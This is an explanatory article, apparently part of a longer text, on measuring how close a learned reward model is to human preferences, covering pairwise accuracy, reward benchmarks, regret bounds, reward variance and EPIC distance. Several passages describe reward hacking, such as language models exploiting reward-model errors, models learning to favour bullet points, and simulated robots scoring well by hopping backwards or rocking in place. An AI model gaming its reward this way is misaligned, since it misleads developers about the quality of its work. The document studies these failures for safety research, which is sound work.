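The argument against expecting disaster is that learned errors are unlikely to fall exactly where an optimiser searches. If the AI at the railway with 20 switches misjudged one state at random, the chance that this would be the worst state is about one in a million.

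But an optimiser searches for high scores, so an error at any state, not just the worst one, can lead to a bad choice if it raises that state's score above the best state's. Suppose the AI mistakenly gives 100 of the million states random scores between 0 and 1, while the best state is correctly scored at 0.9. The chance that at least one of these random scores exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The AI then picks a more or less random state. How bad that is depends on the world. A random setting of the switches might only delay some trains, but Yudkowsky's claim is about a universe in which nearly every arrangement of matter is worthless.

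This calculation assumes that errors are independent and can be any size. A neural network that gives similar states similar scores may make many small errors and few large ones. If all the errors are small, even full optimisation does little harm. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how large the errors become in the states that a strong optimiser can reach, and about whether those states are bad. (Tail conditions describe the same problem for errors that are independent of true value.)

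Yudkowsky expects large errors far from the training data. He argues that a capable AI will correct its beliefs about the world because reality "hits back" at wrong predictions (quoted in Carlsmith), but nothing similar corrects a utility function that fits all the test cases and differs from human values elsewhere.

Carlsmith points out that the argument, as stated, applies to people too. No two people have exactly the same values, so if every small difference were disastrous under extreme optimisation, almost everyone's ideal future would be worthless to everyone else. Carlsmith thinks many people's ideal futures would be much better than that by other people's standards, and suggests that the human case could show how far the argument holds for different kinds of AI. Some human differences do seem to grow under optimisation. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness, and negative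 utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, agree about most everyday choices, but under extreme optimisation classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

The most direct evidence that could narrow the disagreement would come from optimising a learned function at increasing strength and having people rate the highest-scoring results. If their ratings level off, the function's errors are probably small for the results that optimisation selects. If the ratings fall, the size of the fall would show how much harm the errors do. Existing experiments on language models mostly use another reward model in place of people, so they can't reveal errors that both models share.

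Researchers could also train many functions on the same data from different random starting points. If each function's highest-scoring outcome scores badly on the others, the errors are largely independent, and an AI could avoid many of them by choosing only outcomes that score well on all the functions. Neth notes that machine learning researchers already use sets of proxies in this way, but that a set can still miss something nobody has measured. Agreement among the functions would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than disagreement would be of danger.

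## Estimating closeness from data

Nobody can look up H. A developer usually has only a sample of human judgements, such as a few thousand pairs of outputs with a record of which one people preferred, and has to decide from that sample whether P or Q is closer. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons between outcomes or outputs.
2. Score each candidate by how many comparisons it gets right.
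3. Check whether the candidates keep their order on comparisons from another source.
4. Optimise each candidate and have people judge the behaviour that results.

The fourth step costs the most, so much of the research asks how far the first three can replace it.

### Pairwise accuracy

A candidate's *pairwise accuracy* is the probability that it puts two options in the same order as H does. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it relative to a distribution over pairs, because someone has to choose which pairs to ask about. That choice can determine how accurate a candidate appears. The table gives the scores of P and Q on five tests built from the same four outcomes.

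| Test | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| All six pairs, equally often | 83% | 50% |
| A against B half the time, the other five pairs equally often | 50% | 70% |
| Pick the best of A, B, C and D | 0% | 100% |
| Pick the best of B, C and D | 100% | 0% |
| All six pairs, equally often, with noisy answers | 73% | 60% |

P ranks only A and B in the wrong order, while Q gets all three pairs among B, C and D wrong. If the comparisons that aren't between A and B are spread evenly over the other five pairs, P makes fewer errors than Q as long as fewer than 37.5% of all comparisons are between A and B.

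The last row assumes that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 0.5, so they sometimes pick the option they like less. Even H would then match only 88% of the answers, so a score of 73% should be compared with 88% rather than 100%. Developers can estimate this ceiling by asking people the same questions twice.

More data reduce the error from chance. Fifty random comparisons with noise-free answers would almost always put P ahead in the first test. Real candidates are often much closer. If two reward models disagree on a tenth of all pairs and differ in accuracy by one percentage point, about 4,000 comparisons are needed to make that difference twice its standard error. But no number of comparisons drawn from the first row's distribution would show that Q scores better under the second row's distribution.

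### Building a benchmark

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of such tests that anyone can run. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. About 70% of the prompts came from real conversations with AI systems and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. The team also checked for overlap with twenty tests that developers commonly use on finished language models. Without that check, a reward model could do well on both the benchmark and one of those tests because it had been trained on the same questions.

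Most items have one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model has to give the good one its highest score. Guessing yields 25%, compared with 50% for pairs. The team decided which answers were good in a different way for each area:

- For factual accuracy, two language models had to agree.
- For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a program checked the text.
- For mathematics, the team took the majority answer and then verified every item by hand.

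H in this benchmark therefore mostly represents correctness rather than taste. Malik and colleagues chose this because preferences are subjective. A high score shows that a reward model can spot a wrong answer, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would trade off honesty against kindness.

One area of the benchmark, called Ties, tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good answers, which accuracy doesn't measure. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. If a reward model scored "red" much higher than "green", a language model trained with it would learn to say "red" every time. The benchmark checks whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

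### Low error and high regret

Even if developers can measure a candidate's errors directly, on H's own scale, a small average error doesn't guarantee low regret. Suppose a candidate scores A to D as (10, 11, 2, 0), which matches H except that B is 11 instead of 4. If B makes up 1% of the test data and the other three outcomes 33% each, the average error is 0.07 and the pairwise accuracy is 99%. An AI that fully optimises the candidate chooses B and loses 6. If B made up only 0.01% of the data, the average error would fall to 0.0007, but the loss would still be 6.

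If the data cover every outcome well, a small average error guarantees a small regret. Let ε be the average error, and suppose that every outcome makes up at least a share w of the data. As in the proof that STARC distances are sound, the regret is at most the sum of the candidate's errors on the chosen option and the best one. Those two errors contribute at least w × regret to the average error, so the regret is at most ε/w, a bound that weakens as w shrinks.

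In the example with 1% of the data on B, the limit is 0.07/0.01 = 7, close to the actual loss of 6. For any fixed data that cover every outcome, regret goes to zero as the error does, but the error may have to be very small. With a million possible outputs, w is at most one in a million, so guaranteeing a regret below 1 requires an average error below one in a million. Language models can produce far more than a million different answers, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation moves them towards answers that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

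How much a penalty for leaving the reference policy helps depends on the size of the error. Suppose the reference policy produces the outcomes in the same proportions as the data, and the AI maximises its average score minus β × KL divergence. With β = 1, the candidate that scores B at 11 gives an average true utility of 9.5, because B is too rare for a small advantage in score to make it likely. If the candidate scores B at 20 instead, the average error is still only 0.16, but the AI chooses B more than 99% of the time under the same penalty, for a true utility of 4.0. In general, B becomes more likely than A once its score exceeds A's by β × log 33, or about 3.5β.

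Capping the scores closes this gap. If all scores lie between 0 and 10 and β = 1, no outcome can become more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was under the reference policy. An error on a one-in-a-million outcome then affects at most about 2% of the AI's choices. The average error under the trained policy is at most 22,000 times the average error on the data, which is a weak guarantee. A larger β strengthens it and keeps the AI closer to the reference policy.

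Stopping training early has a similar effect. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves, for a simplified model of policy gradient training, that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs hardly change the trained policy. The probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on their benchmark track how well reward models perform in two uses. In the first, best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They tested 113 reward models with 16 answers per prompt, on tasks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. Across the reward models, average benchmark score and average task performance had a correlation of 0.87.

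Picking the best of 16 answers is mild optimisation. It can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, so the reward model mostly scores the kinds of answers it can score accurately. The benchmark also has the same form as the task, since both involve picking the best of several answers.

The second use was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common training algorithm. The team trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the language model. These were built on a different model family from the language model, or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore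 advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own system instead of downloading the reward model. Their results show each reward model at its best, because they report the best checkpoint over several training settings.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

Razin and colleagues explain part of this with *reward variance*, which measures how much a reward model's scores differ among the outputs that the language model is likely to produce. If the scores hardly differ, training gets little signal about which outputs to favor. They prove that raising the true reward by a given amount takes a minimum training time proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance multiplies this minimum by ten.

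A function that ranks every outcome correctly can still have this problem. The function (4.03, 4.02, 4.01, 4.00) puts A to D in the right order, but exponential weighting with k = 1 raises average true utility only from 4 to 4.04. P, which wrongly ranks B above A, raises it to 5.61 with the same k. Multiplying the scores by a large number would fix this example, but it wouldn't help with a reward model whose scores vary widely over outputs the language model almost never produces and are nearly the same for all the common ones.

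They also prove that a reward model with almost no pairwise accuracy can raise the true reward quickly if it scores one very good output much higher than everything else. Q resembles such a model because it is right about A but reverses the order of the rest.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using another reward model in place of human judgement. They varied how much of each reward model's training data came from the language model's own outputs. The table shows the two extremes of this range, along with the true reward and a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were deliberately compressed. All scores are on a common scale.

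| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own outputs | Accuracy on other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own outputs | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained only on other outputs | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfectly accurate but compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs, and −0.51 with accuracy on other outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The comparison covered only a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlations don't mean that accuracy does harm. For the first few passes, some learned reward models worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the true reward they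 produced levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Variance therefore matters most for the speed of early progress, while accuracy matters most for how long training can safely continue.

When the team repeated the test with four public reward models, the best one also depended on the language model. A leaderboard with one score per reward model can't show this.

### Which mistakes matter

The same group's follow-up, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examines which ranking mistakes do harm. In one of its simulations, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the mediocre output is much more common at first, training concentrates on it and then stalls. Scoring it at −1 is an error by any distance measure, but it lets the AI learn the best output without first settling on the mediocre one.

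The paper turns this into a *harm-aware accuracy*. A wrongly ordered pair doesn't count against the reward model if the output that people rejected scores below the language model's current average, because training will move away from that output anyway. Suppose people currently choose A 40% of the time and each of the other outcomes 20% of the time. The average score under Q is then 5.2. Q's three mistakes favour C or D, which it scores at 2 and 4, both below the average, so its harm-aware accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. P's one mistake favours B, which it scores at 10, above its average of 6, so the mistake still counts and P's accuracy stays at 83%. Q therefore scores higher on the adjusted measure, which is the right result as long as A remains available.

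Largely the same people wrote both studies, and both use the same reward model as a substitute for human judgement. In the follow-up, they trained each of four language models with 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. So far, knowing which mistakes are harmless in theory has improved prediction only modestly.

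Checking reward models' reasons brought a larger improvement. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write an explanation before choosing between two answers. Two of these models differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same language model, the language model's performance kept improving with one and collapsed with the other.

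The difference lay in why the reward models chose correctly. In one example, a user describes a presentation that went terribly. Both the reward model and the reference judgement prefer the sympathetic answer, but the reward model prefers it because it has bullet points. A language model trained on such choices learns to write bullet points. The reward model that led to the collapse gave a wrong reason for 37% to 62% of its correct choices, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for the other reward model.

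Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained model's average performance. Counting a choice as correct only if the reason was also right raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. The result rests on few reward models, several of which the team had trained for this purpose, and one language model both wrote the reference reasons for most of the data and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. The result still fits the argument about coverage, because a reward model that relies on bullet points can be right on nearly every test pair and wrong about the outputs that training produces.

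Accuracy did better in an earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), where it was the best predictor of how much people liked the trained models. According to Lai and colleagues, that study trained the language models on a fixed set of comparisons. This gives a language model less opportunity to exploit the reward model's weaknesses than reinforcement learning does. The 2024 study also found that a reward model's weaker results predicted human preference better than its average, because a language model can exploit even one weak area.

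Together, these experiments support using a benchmark to discard poor candidates and to choose a reward model for best-of-N sampling, but not using benchmark scores alone to choose among good candidates for reinforcement learning.

### A test of EPIC distance

The largest recent test of whether a distance between reward functions does better than accuracy comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026). It studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, uses it to train a robot in simulation, looks at the result and revises the code. The designers of each simulated task wrote a *reference reward* for it, which the language model doesn't see.

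The team ran four such systems for five rounds each, with ten repetitions, on ten robot-arm tasks and four movement tasks. After each round, they computed the EPIC distance between the best reward function so far and the reference reward, using 1,024 transitions from a competent policy. They then compared this distance with the trained robot's rank on that task's benchmark.

| | Robot-arm tasks | Movement tasks |
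|---|---|---|
| Distance of the written rewards | About 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.45 |
| Distance of random rewards | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Correlation between distance and benchmark rank | −0.08 | +0.08 |

Overall, a smaller distance barely predicted performance, although the correlation on single tasks reached 0.4 in either direction. Revising the rewards did not bring them closer to the reference either. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of system and task, and rose in ten. The distance measure, the reference or the benchmark could be responsible for these results.

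There are two reasons to doubt the distance, or at least this use of it. The transitions came from a policy that already performs the task well, so they can't reveal whether a reward function favours strange behaviour elsewhere. EPIC also ignores potential shaping, which can change how easily a robot learns from a reward without changing what the reward favours. The robots had limited training, so their results depended on both.

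The candidates were also very similar. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92 with the reference after canonicalisation, and every candidate had already won its round. EPIC separated good from bad reward models in Gleave and colleagues' maze, where the distances ranged from about 0.03 to 0.9. It may fail to rank a group of good candidates because their distances span a much narrower range.

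The reference is a weak substitute for H. For the robot-arm tasks, it gives points for reaching, grasping and placing, while the benchmark records only whether the robot succeeds at some point during an episode. A reward function can therefore value reaching differently from the reference and still lead to perfect success. References can also be plainly wrong. In separate tasks with a humanoid robot, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The team then wrote two policies by hand that earned a similar reward, one by hopping backwards and the other by rocking in place.

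The benchmark seems to be less of a problem, at least for the robot arms. Two team members watched recordings and rated whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark at 0.78 on the robot-arm tasks and 0.57 on the movement tasks. However, the team describes only four of the ten robot-arm tasks as unsaturated. On a saturated task, nearly every reward function leads to success, so the ranking of reward functions is mostly chance and no distance could predict it.

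The most likely explanation is that EPIC measures whether two reward functions favour the same behaviour in the long run, whereas the benchmark measured what a robot learned in a limited time. The result is a good reason not to use EPIC to choose among plausible reward functions for training, but it is weaker evidence about whether EPIC can detect a dangerous one. Repeating the test on the unsaturated tasks, with longer training and with transitions from each candidate's own policy, would help distinguish between the explanations.

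### Comparison through a stand-in

Nearly all of these experiments use another function in place of H. If this stand-in is within ε of H, then by the triangle inequality, a candidate's distances from the stand-in and from H differ by at most ε. Ranking two candidates by their distance from the stand-in is certain to give the right order only if those distances differ by more than 2ε.

Take the stand-in (10, 2, 2, 1), which underrates B by 2 and overrates D by 1. Its Pearson distance from H is 0.15.

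| | Distance from the stand-in | Possible distance from H | Actual distance from H |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.47 | 0.32 to 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Q | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 | 0.38 |

Q looks twice as close to H as P does, although P is slightly closer. The gap between the two estimates is 0.23, which is smaller than 2ε, or 0.29, so their order could be wrong.

The same reasoning applies to pairwise accuracy, because the share of pairs on which two functions disagree also satisfies the triangle inequality. If a stand-in agrees with people on 75% of pairs, and a candidate agrees with the stand-in on 90% of the same pairs, then the candidate agrees with people on between 65% and 85% of them. If an experiment reports only the 90%, readers can't tell how often the candidate agrees with people.

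When no stand-in is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the candidates with each other. Reward models trained with different methods or data may form clusters, and a large cluster is more likely to be correct because several methods produced it independently. If researchers can work out what one member of a cluster rewards, they can use the regret bound to draw conclusions about the rest. However, reward models trained on the same biased comparisons would also cluster tightly, because they would share the same mistake.

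### Verifying alignment with a few questions

Developers sometimes need to know only whether a candidate is close enough to use. *Alignment verification* is the search for a short test that a candidate can pass only if its preferences are close to H. A well-chosen test can be much shorter than a random one.

Checking that a candidate puts n outcomes in the right order only requires asking about neighbours in H's order, which takes n − 1 questions instead of n(n − 1)/2. For A to D, the questions are A or B, B or C, and C or D. P gets the first wrong, and Q gets the other two wrong.

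Checking preferences over lotteries takes slightly more. On H, B is as good as a 40% chance of A with D otherwise, and C is as good as a 20% chance. Five questions are enough:

- Is A better than D?
- Is B better than a 39% chance of A, and worse than a 41% chance?
- Is C better than a 19% chance of A, and worse than a 21% chance?

If a candidate matches H's answers to all five questions, it differs from H by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its regret on any menu of lotteries over these outcomes is therefore at most 0.02 of the range, or 0.2, by the same argument as for average error. Pairwise accuracy on a random sample does not guarantee such a bound.

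The test is short only because the tester already knows a great deal. The tester must know H well enough to choose the percentages and must have a complete list of outcomes. With a million unrelated outcomes, this method needs about two million questions. If both functions are weighted sums of ten features, about twenty questions on trade-offs between features are enough, provided nothing else matters. A test that questions an AI system, rather than reading scores from a function, also assumes that the system's answers reflect what it will pursue.

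Developers already use a rough version of this. CARD, one of the reward-writing systems in the October study, keeps recordings of earlier attempts and checks whether each new reward function scores the successful ones above the failures. If it doesn't, CARD skips the training. Failing the check is evidence of a real fault, found without a training run. Passing it proves little, because the recordings contain only behaviour that earlier reward functions produced.

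### Warning signs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns developers never to evaluate a system only with the reward model that trained it, because training has already searched for that model's mistakes. The textbook pairs several other measurements with the failures they detect. Those pairings and the experiments above suggest treating an estimate of closeness with suspicion in these cases:

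- The reward model's score keeps rising during training, but people who compare the new outputs with the old ones no longer prefer them.
- The improvement shrinks or disappears when people compare answers of equal length.
- KL divergence from the reference policy has grown far beyond its value when the developers collected their comparisons. The test data then describe outputs that the system no longer produces.
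- The candidates change places when the test uses the system's own outputs, or when some types of pair get more weight.
- The reward model is badly calibrated. For example, its scores imply that people will prefer an answer 95% of the time, and they do so 70% of the time.
- A good average hides one area with poor results.
- The candidate makes the right choices for reasons that people reject.
- A deliberately silly policy, such as the robot that hops backwards, earns a high score.

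The last check is to think of a bad way to earn the reward, write it down and score it. This requires no training or new human comparisons. Failing to find one that scores well is only weak reassurance, because an optimiser can try far more possibilities than a person can.
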